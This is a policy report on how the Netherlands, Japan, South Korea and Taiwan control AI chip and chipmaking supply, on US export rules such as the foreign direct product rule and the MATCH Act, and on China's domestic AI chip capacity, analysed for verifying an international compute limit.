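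South Korea could also count its HBM accurately. Bernstein made its estimates from public export statistics for the provinces where each company makes or packages its HBM, and the Korean government could do much better with company records and serial numbers. The export statistics show 22% of September's HBM exports going to Malaysia, so inspectors would have to follow some of the memory through other countries.

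### Taiwan: fabrication and advanced packaging

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These figures include older chips for cars and appliances. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity (range 85% to 95%) for the most advanced processes, which AI chips use.

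Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). That share will fall as TSMC builds abroad. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, but only one of TSMC's six planned Arizona plants was operating as of May 2026. Samsung and Intel are the nearest substitutes for TSMC, but moving an existing design to either would mean reworking it for a different manufacturing process, which often takes more than a year.

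TSMC also dominates the packaging of AI chips, using a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. Packaging capacity was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Intel and the American packaging firm Amkor offer alternatives. The speed of TSMC's expansion suggests that a well-funded rival might build useful capacity in a few years, much sooner than it could copy an EUV machine.

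AI chips used more than 90% of CoWoS packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of the most advanced logic wafers. If TSMC cut its wafer output by 10%, AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers and lose almost nothing, but a 10% cut in packaging would reduce AI chip output by nearly 10%.

An inspector watching wafers would have to pick out the one in eight that carries AI chips, whereas nearly everything on a CoWoS packaging line is an AI chip. Packaging is therefore the best single place to count the processors that American companies buy.

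Taiwan can also act faster than the other three. It could stop finished chips at the airport immediately. Halting new packaging work would reduce output after about eight weeks, and halting fabrication would do so after ten to sixteen weeks, depending on whether TSMC stopped completing wafers or stopped earlier in the process. None of these measures would affect chips that have already left Taiwan. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, equal to nearly two weeks of world output at the 2026 rate.

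### Whose chips a refusal would stop

If Taiwan and South Korea both stopped supplying American companies, new AI chips would become scarce in the United States within a few months. To limit China's own chip production, foreign governments would have to withhold chipmaking machines, parts and servicing, because a halt at TSMC would not reduce the number of Ascend chips. These measures would take longer to have an effect.

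Memory is a partial exception, because Chinese AI chips also need HBM. But US rules already restrict HBM sales to China, so South Korea has little left to withhold openly.

If the agreement relied on suppliers refusing to sell to a party that breached it, the United States could lose supplies within months, while China might have more than a year before its factories suffered. This difference favors China in theory, but Beijing would doubt that Taiwan or South Korea would ever refuse an American buyer, since both depend on American military support. Washington would worry that the penalty for a Chinese breach would come too late.

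### What each government may legally forbid

Export law gives governments several ways to stop a sale. A list-based control requires a licence for named goods. An end-user control applies to named buyers. A catch-all rule covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose. A services control limits the work that companies and nationals may do for foreign clients, such as repairing a machine, even if they supply no listed goods.

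A CSIS survey of export control powers in early 2025 found that all four governments could put AI chips and chipmaking equipment on a national control list without waiting for an international body. Their other powers were narrower. Catch-all rules covered only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, except possibly in the EU, and controls on services covered only weapons of mass destruction. The United States treats help for advanced chipmaking in China as possible support for such weapons, but its allies do not interpret their own laws that way.

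**Netherlands.** The Dutch government decides whether to grant ASML export licences, within EU rules. EU Regulation 2021/821 contains a common control list, and Article 9 lets a member state control other goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used that article in June 2023 to require licences for more chipmaking equipment. The EU cannot make the Netherlands add chip equipment to its national list. Neither the EU nor its members keep a list of restricted end users, so the Netherlands could block a named company only through sanctions, which normally require unanimous agreement among EU governments.

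Dutch control over servicing is stronger than the narrow services rule suggests. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, has described licences for maintenance and spare parts on ASML's best immersion machines in China. This is probably because repairs use parts, software and technical data that the government can put on its export control list. The government would find it harder to stop an engineer who gave only general advice.

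**Japan.** The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 lets the government add goods to its list of controlled exports. In 2023 the government used the act to control 23 types of chipmaking equipment. American officials generally presume they will refuse a licence for controlled chips going to China, but Japanese officials do not start with that presumption. Japan's end-user list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

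**South Korea.** Besides its export list, South Korea has a law to protect industrial technology. The government has used it repeatedly to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, even without a direct military connection. But the law was meant to protect Korean competitiveness, so it might be an awkward basis for refusing ordinary sales of memory chips to a third country.

Of the four, Taiwan has the broadest powers over its own people and firms. Several rules outside its export-control law limit the help they can give China's chip industry. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its list of buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. CSIS had earlier found no public case of an ally putting end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies.

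These export licensing powers would let the four governments refuse chip and equipment sales under a compute limit. They do not clearly permit a government to show TSMC's or SK hynix's order books, which contain customers' trade secrets, to American and Chinese inspectors. For that, all four would probably need new legislation, or contracts in which the companies and their customers consent to the disclosure.

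Buyers also stock up between the announcement of new controls and their enforcement. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their 2023 controls in March, but Japan didn't enforce its rules until July, and the Netherlands until September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from those two countries. If a supplier state announced six months in advance that it would join a compute limit, it could set off a similar rush for chips.

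### What each stands to lose

China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025. ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, or around €9 billion of its forecast sales. It could probably sell many of those machines elsewhere, since it does not expect its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to meet demand. Tokyo Electron earned about 40% of its sales in China in the year to March 2025. TSMC is less exposed, with about 10% of its revenue coming from Chinese customers. For Samsung and SK hynix, the larger worry is their memory factories in China, which Beijing could obstruct through permits or inspections.

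A compute limit could cost the suppliers more than losing the Chinese market, because it might reduce demand everywhere. TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 68% of it came from high-performance computing, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is nearly $32 billion, although the category includes other processors besides AI chips. If demand fell, chipmakers would cancel factories, and ASML would lose orders just when it needed other customers to replace its Chinese ones.

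South Korea has more other business to fall back on. When problems with its newest HBM caused delays this year, SK hynix switched some capacity to ordinary server and low-power memory. The DRAM market was nearly five times as large in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, though much of that demand also comes from AI and might fall under a cap.

The size of these losses depends on what the parties limit. A 10²⁷ FLOP cap on training runs, or a rule that chips be kept in monitored buildings, might barely reduce sales. The MIRI draft, with its 10²⁴ FLOP cap, would remove most of the reason to buy large numbers of AI chips. TSMC, SK hynix and Samsung would have good reason to lobby against it unless someone compensated them.

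China can retaliate much faster than a Dutch servicing ban would take effect. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The plant packages simple chips that sell for pennies, but carmakers needed them, and some had to cut production within weeks. China began to allow exemptions in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The order was not an export control, but the case showed how quickly China could hurt European industry by withholding a product that few people had thought about.

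Japan has had similar trouble. During a territorial dispute in 2010, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. In January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to any other user who might strengthen it. A day later, it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use. Japan has been reducing its dependence on Chinese minerals for some fifteen years but still relies on them.

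China put pressure on South Korea in 2017 over an American missile-defence system, mainly by cutting group tourism and closing shops owned by the Korean company Lotte. Taiwan is vulnerable to cuts in mineral supplies. Chinese exports of germanium to the island fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. China also refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, and the Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade even if other countries build alternatives. China can also apply its export controls to goods made abroad, and it has issued decrees against complying with foreign sanctions.

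All these cases arose from measures that Beijing opposed. If China had signed a compute limit, it would have little reason to punish the Netherlands or South Korea for refusing chips or machines to a third country trying to exceed the limit. The risk of retaliation would return if the suppliers acted against China itself, for instance after an accusation of cheating that Beijing denied. Suppliers would be safer if China had agreed beforehand on who decides whether a breach has occurred and what suppliers must then stop selling.

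### The four compared

| | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products and firms** | EUV and immersion machines, servicing (ASML) | Coating, cleaning and etching machines (Tokyo Electron, Screen); photoresist (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others); wafers (Shin-Etsu, SUMCO) | HBM (SK hynix, Samsung) | Fabrication and advanced packaging (TSMC) |
| **Market share, 2025–26** | All EUV; most immersion | Roughly 90% of coater-developers and advanced photoresist; about half of wafers | 83% of HBM | About 90% of the most advanced logic chips |
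| **Nearest substitute** | None for EUV; Nikon for immersion | Lam Research (etching), DuPont (photoresist), GlobalWafers (wafers) | Micron | Samsung and Intel; Amkor for packaging |
| **Delay before AI chip output falls** | Years for new machines; 12–18 months for servicing | Years for machines; perhaps five months for photoresist | Two to four months | Finished chips at once; packaging two months; fabrication up to four |
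| **What it can count** | Machines | Machines and blank wafers | Memory stacks | Processors and packaged chips |
| **Legal powers** | National list under EU Article 9; named buyers only through sanctions | National list under the 1949 act; narrow end-user list | National list; technology-protection law | National list; end-user list with Huawei and SMIC; limits on its own nationals |
| **Main sales at risk** | China, about 20% of ASML's 2026 sales | China, about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 | HBM, about $16 billion a quarter | High-performance computing, 68% of TSMC's revenue |
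| **Chinese pressure so far** | Nexperia chips, 2025 | Rare earths, 2010; dual-use goods, 2026 | Tourism and shops, 2017 | Germanium, 2022–24 |

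## How the United States brought allied suppliers into its chip controls

The supplier states might never have to sign a compute limit if US law determined what their companies could sell. The United States claims authority over sales of many chips and chipmaking machines made abroad. Since 2022 it has used this claim, along with extensive diplomacy, to keep the most advanced chips and equipment out of China.

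### How US law reaches a Korean memory chip

Export controls normally cover goods leaving the country that imposes them. But the foreign direct product rule requires a US licence for some goods that have never been in the United States, because their makers used American technology.

Suppose a Chinese company that designs AI processors orders HBM from SK hynix. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, would apply the rule roughly like this:

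1. Officials look at how SK hynix makes the memory. Its factories use etching and deposition machines from American firms such as Lam Research and Applied Materials. One American machine that is essential to production can be enough to bring the factory's output under the rule.
2. They check whether the product is on a US control list. HBM above a certain bandwidth for its size has been on the list since December 2024.
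3. They look at the buyer and the destination. HBM on the list needs a licence if it is going to China.
4. SK hynix must therefore apply to BIS, just as it would if it were shipping from California. BIS would normally refuse.

American officials cannot stop a shipment from leaving South Korea, but they can fine SK hynix or cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software, which a memory factory would not run for long without. This threat has worked on large companies before. When the United States applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which was then its second-largest customer.

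Under a related rule, the US claims control over most foreign goods going to China if American parts make up more than 25% of their value. An EUV machine that ASML had sold to a Chinese customer fell below that threshold, so Washington could not use the rule to block it. According to Amuse on X's opinion newsletter *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister instead. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment and let the export licence lapse, and the machine never shipped.

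BIS has since cut the threshold to zero for some machines. In October 2023 it did this for certain older ASML immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, unless the country that made them controlled their export itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained control over exports of the two models concerned by adopting a restriction that the United States wanted. Licensing then moved from Washington to The Hague, as Amuse on X notes from ASML's disclosures.

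The Entity List names foreign organisations, and a supplier needs a US licence to send them anything under US jurisdiction. A listing does not always stop trade. SMIC has been on the list since 2020, but BIS continued to license equipment sales to it, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

Washington also exempts some allies. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking machines made abroad but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted similar controls. It did not exempt South Korea. The exemption is a political choice, since the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that the rule could legally cover any foreign chipmaking machine. Every such machine contains chips, and American technology helped to make nearly all of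 those chips.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It had consulted its allies but did not wait for them to act. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written a few months later, called this "a major diplomatic gamble".

The equipment rules aimed to stop Chinese companies from making three kinds of chip: processors at the 16-nanometre generation or better, DRAM at 18 nanometres or better, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. They listed 11 types of machine that only advanced factories need, and BIS would by default refuse licences to supply them to any Chinese-owned factory. General-purpose machines needed a licence only if they were going to a factory making advanced chips. Without a licence, SMIC could therefore buy neither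 kind for its 14-nanometre lines, but it could still buy general-purpose machines for its 28-nanometre lines.

CSIS gives two reasons why Washington moved first. Chinese companies were rushing to buy equipment before controls arrived, and a long negotiation would have given them time to stock up. The administration also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself. American firms' position was strong enough for the United States to hold China back alone for a while. CSIS thought China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines by itself, but that Dutch or Japanese help could have had Chinese factories running again in a year or two.

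The US mainly asked the Netherlands and Japan to keep their companies from filling orders that American companies had to refuse, and to withhold advanced lithography machines from China. Biden pressed their prime ministers separately in January 2023, and officials from both countries then came to Washington. *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) reported a deal, citing one unnamed person. The White House declined to comment, and ASML said it did not know the details. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because parts of it remained unsettled. None of the three governments published a text, probably because they wanted to give China less reason to retaliate.

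Japan and the Netherlands acted through their own laws because they could not expect agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control forum that includes Russia. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heating, lithography, etching and inspection. The Netherlands had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and on 1 September 2023 it also began controlling ASML's newer immersion machines and some deposition equipment.

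| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equipment listed** | 11 types for advanced factories | 23 types | Newer immersion machines, some deposition equipment |
| **Destinations** | China | All, with easier terms for 42 friendly countries and regions | All outside the EU |
| **Decision on licences** | Presumed refusal for Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | Case by case |
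| **Unlisted machines for an advanced Chinese factory** | Licence required | Mostly free to sell | Mostly free to sell |
| **Servicing and advice** | American staff and companies need a licence | No comparable ban | No comparable ban; licences for some parts and software |

Both allies agreed to restrict exports of the most important chipmaking machines, but kept control over who received a licence. Neither named China in its rules or restricted its own citizens as the United States had.

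Taiwan and South Korea took no such step. Taiwan announced that it would support enforcement of the US foreign direct product rule. The United States gave Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep equipping their factories in China.

### What China bought during the gap and afterwards

The Japanese rules took effect nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules nearly eleven months after. Chinese customers rushed to buy before the new rules applied. ASML's quarterly results show that China's share of its machine sales by value rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. Part of this rise came from older Chinese orders that ASML had been too busy to fill.

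The buying continued even after the gap closed. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts China's share of ASML's equipment sales at about 15% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. It also cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. If the estimate is right, more than half arrived after the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect.

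The House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales data from the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. They sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and China's share of their combined revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. China accounted for as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36% of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

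The committee did not allege that any of these sales were illegal. Three features of the rules allowed them:

- Older immersion machines stayed available to most Chinese buyers. ASML sold a majority of its immersion machines to China in 2024, and these can make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times.
- General-purpose machines needed no licence unless they were going to a restricted company or an advanced factory. A buyer could divert them later, or use them to make better chips than regulators had expected.
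- Restrictions on named companies were easy to get around. Huawei worked with a network of chipmakers, and three of them, SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu, joined the Entity List only in December 2024. By then all five toolmakers counted them among their top 30 Chinese customers.

For four of the five toolmakers, 45% of Chinese revenue in 2022–24 came from companies that were restricted by the time the House Select Committee on the CCP published its report. That figure overstates sales to restricted companies, since some of the buyers were not yet restricted when they bought the machines, and the committee was arguing for tougher controls. Its comparison between toolmakers is more convincing. As Washington tightened the rules on American toolmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese buyers. CSIS had expected the 2023 understanding to prevent this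 substitution, but it seems to have done so only for the machines on the lists.

The controls still had some effect. The committee found that China's capacity to make advanced processors, mainly at SMIC, had grown only a little since 2020. Coordination had kept the best machines out of China, though most others still arrived. That might be enough to slow a rival down, but not to support a compute limit that relied on knowing how many chips China could make, because each unrestricted machine adds some capacity and supplier governments have no reason to track it.

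### Pressure on South Korea and the Netherlands

Since 2024 the United States has relied more on legal compulsion, though it has used it differently with each ally.

South Korea is exposed to American pressure through its companies' factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. All three plants need American machines and parts. In 2023 BIS replaced the one-year authorisations of 2022 with open-ended ones. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw these at the end of the year, and then granted licences for 2026 only. A company that needs a new licence every year has a strong reason to cooperate on other things, such as refusing to sell HBM to China. Washington can therefore press Seoul without a treaty or even a new rule.

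The Netherlands is harder to pressure, because ASML has no close competitor and the Dutch government issues its export licences. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies a deadline. Within 60 days of enactment, US officials would list the equipment that China cannot yet make well enough or in sufficient volume. They would ask each supplier country to stop selling it to China and to refuse to service equipment at listed Chinese factories. After 150 days, or up to 240 with a waiver, they would certify whether each country had complied. The Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself if a country had not complied, diplomacy was exhausted and delay would harm US security.

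The bill's legal basis covers foreign machines with any American content, and machines containing chips presumably made with American technology. Its list includes every deep-ultraviolet immersion machine and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory. An ally could escape the US controls by adopting its own with "the same practical effect", but Washington would reimpose the US controls if that ally later weakened its rules.

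The countrywide ban would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, an exemption that protects Samsung and SK hynix. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* suggests that the two companies might benefit if the bill held back Chinese memory makers. The Netherlands would have no similar benefit, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened one provision, replacing an outright ban on toolmakers servicing restricted machines with a requirement that they get US permission.

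The Dutch government is trying to block a US bill that would restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. Germany and the EU have also objected. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026).

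The Dutch object partly to who decides. The Netherlands accepted restrictions on ASML in 2019, 2023 and 2024, each time under its own law. They also object to the substance of a wider ban. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, like its chief executive, expects such a ban to spur China's own toolmakers. Dutch politicians complain of a double standard, since Washington wants to block European machines while allowing American firms to sell some AI chips to China. That complaint may lose some force because Nvidia says it has stopped selling its H200 there, and the same defence bill would bar sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months.

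MATCH would also make it harder for the United States to bargain with China. The Senate text lets the Commerce Department lift the controls it has imposed on an ally's machines once that ally adopts equivalent ones, but it has no clause for lifting them in return for Chinese concessions. If Beijing asked for better access to chipmaking machines in return for a compute limit, the president would probably have to go back to Congress. Beijing already objects to the bill, and in July it denounced the plan to put MATCH and two other chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

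### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

The foreign direct product rule and related rules control where chips go, but not who rents them. The US rule on remote use, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world, whether in Osaka, Rotterdam or Malaysia, if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other restricted countries.

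BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 16,000 with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At the optimistic speed MIRI's researchers assume, 750 H100s would need about 16 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than four years to reach 10²⁶. A threshold this high could support a loose cap, but someone could break MIRI's cap without needing a licence.

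Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that BIS adds together data centres that work as one system, and that the rule still applies if an owner starts renting to Chinese customers after the chips arrive. American chips inside a foreign-made server count, however small their share of its value. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data centre will not provide information about its customers. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

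The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt there if they report their shipments monthly. BIS will consider how well each country runs its own export controls and how far it cooperates with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States. Days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister responded to concerns about smuggling by saying that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

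A less prominent part of the rule affects the supplier states more directly. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that many advanced processors are AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The new rule makes this harder to show when the chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in Taiwan and most allied countries can qualify as authorised, but Israeli ones cannot. The US rule therefore requires TSMC to check who designed a chip and what it is for before shipping it, and it did not need approval from Taiwan's government.

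This is quite close to what an inspector would want from TSMC under a compute limit. The United States has formally dropped the wider AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences almost everywhere, but it has kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. In principle, Washington could use that rule to stop a third country from assembling a large undeclared cluster, as long as the chips came from factories that use American technology.

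### A cap that also binds American companies

US compulsion might well be enough at first to apply a compute limit to countries outside the agreement. If one of their governments ordered 100,000 Nvidia chips, BIS could require a licence and refuse it. The supplier states would have little reason to object, since such a buyer would matter far less to them than China does, and China would have no reason to object either. But Beijing would have to commit to blocking similar sales from its own factories, because the US has little legal power over chips that China makes and sells without American help.

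US export law does not limit how many chips a company may buy for use in the United States, such as processors that TSMC ships to a data centre in Virginia. A cap on American firms would need domestic legislation, which only Washington could enforce. If the US government broke the cap, or ignored a company that did, the foreign direct product rule would not help China. To cut off supply, Taiwan or South Korea would have to refuse American buyers under its own law. Their factories still need American machines and parts, so Washington could punish them with the same powers it now uses to stop sales to China.

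The suppliers' commercial interests would also be different under a strict cap that bound the United States as well as China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China could not expand, chipmakers would build the factories somewhere else and demand in 2030 would hardly change. KLA's chief executive made a similar point, and the House Select Committee on the CCP quotes both. Their remarks help to explain why the toolmakers could tolerate the controls of 2022 and 2023, since they lost some Chinese orders but expected to gain others elsewhere. A strict cap would prevent demand from shifting to other countries in this way, so the allies' partial willingness in 2023 is weak evidence that they would accept such a cap.

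Beijing would have good reasons not to trust an arrangement that depended on US export law. Only Washington receives the information. The Chip Security Act, another part of the defence package, would require location tracking or a similar safeguard for advanced chips sent abroad, but not for those in American data centres. Washington also changes its rules often and trades them for concessions on other issues. In 2025 Trump suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, and the AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for almost two years without being enforced. China would take a considerable risk by relying on these controls to keep a compute limit in place, because they could disappear in a dispute over tariffs or soybeans.

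Some critics think compelling allies also makes an agreement less likely. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the rivalry and blocked progress towards a shared safety regime with China. The failed Geneva talks, at which the Chinese side focused on export controls, fit this argument. But "blocked" now looks too strong. In the same week of November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the latest chip rules, and Xi and Trump promised closer cooperation on AI, as NDTV reported. The controls seem to make Beijing suspicious of American intentions without stopping it from talking.

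American negotiators could also offer to relax some of the controls in exchange for inspections of Chinese chip factories. China would have more reason to accept if the Netherlands and Japan were ready to relax theirs on the same day. Those two countries tightened their controls in 2023, most of a year after the United States did. Without a prior arrangement, they could take just as long to relax them, and China would have to admit inspectors before it knew whether the chipmaking machines would arrive.

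## How far China can make AI chips without foreign suppliers

Foreign suppliers can neither count nor withhold a part that China makes for itself. If China could make whole AI chips on its own machines, the supplier states would still help to track American chips under a compute limit but would help little with Chinese ones. China is already close to self-sufficiency in some parts and more than a decade away in others.

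### What Huawei makes now

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute production. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected 805,000 for 2025, The Decoder reported. Epoch reached its 2026 figure by estimating how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory would be enough for. The figure matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

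Those 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects from Nvidia this year. Epoch's figure exceeds the rough world total of 20 million used in earlier sections. But a cap applies to the absolute amount of compute, and 880,000 is about three-quarters of what all Chinese companies held at the end of 2025.

| Ascend model, 2026 | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
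|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Samsung HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column divides Epoch's total using Epoch's finding that an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. On these numbers, chips equivalent to about 385,000 H100s use foreign memory, and China could make the rest, equivalent to about 495,000 H100s, without it. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products.

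Rated speed also overstates how well the Ascends perform in practice, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Training on Chinese chips is possible, though. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relied entirely on them.

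The supply of Chinese AI chips is tight. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them at one site in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch's estimate for 2026. Huawei has brought forward the 950DT's successor to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips this year, but according to Tom's Hardware it needs the same scarce memory and factory time as Huawei.

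### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's AI chip production more than anything else, according to Epoch. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and two Chinese firms, CXMT and the smaller XMC.

CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly from a low base. SemiAnalysis estimates that it used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch estimated how many chips this HBM could supply by assuming a five-month production lag and that Huawei's share would fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for supply. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year in 2028 using only Chinese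 HBM.

The range for 2030 is much wider. In Epoch's optimistic case, China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, enough for Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch also cites an estimate of 1.4 million wafers for total Chinese memory capacity. Epoch presents its 2030 figure as a rough calculation. Reaching it would require 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, so Chinese firms would have to equip many new factories.

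Huawei's 950PR gets around the memory shortage by using slower memory that is easier to get. Huawei therefore designed the chip for the part of answering a query that depends least on memory speed. Huawei's published plans do not include more chips with this kind of memory, but a government that wanted more raw computation could ask for them. Such chips would not appear in South Korean records.

### Processors

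SMIC, which makes the processors, has gone further without EUV than many people expected. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV, has 107.7 million, according to Xataka's *SMIC ya tiene lista la tecnología de fabricación de chips más avanzada*. But N6 is several years old. The process used for Nvidia's current Rubin chips is about twice as dense as N+3, and Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly that lead through 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of the same phone chip also found a large gap in energy efficiency.

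Estimates of how many wafers SMIC can process at this level differ. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative estimate of 45,000 a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources, who put China's output of 7-nanometre-class chips and better at under 20,000 wafers in early 2026, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within two years. The figures may differ partly because SemiAnalysis estimates capacity and Nikkei's sources describe output.

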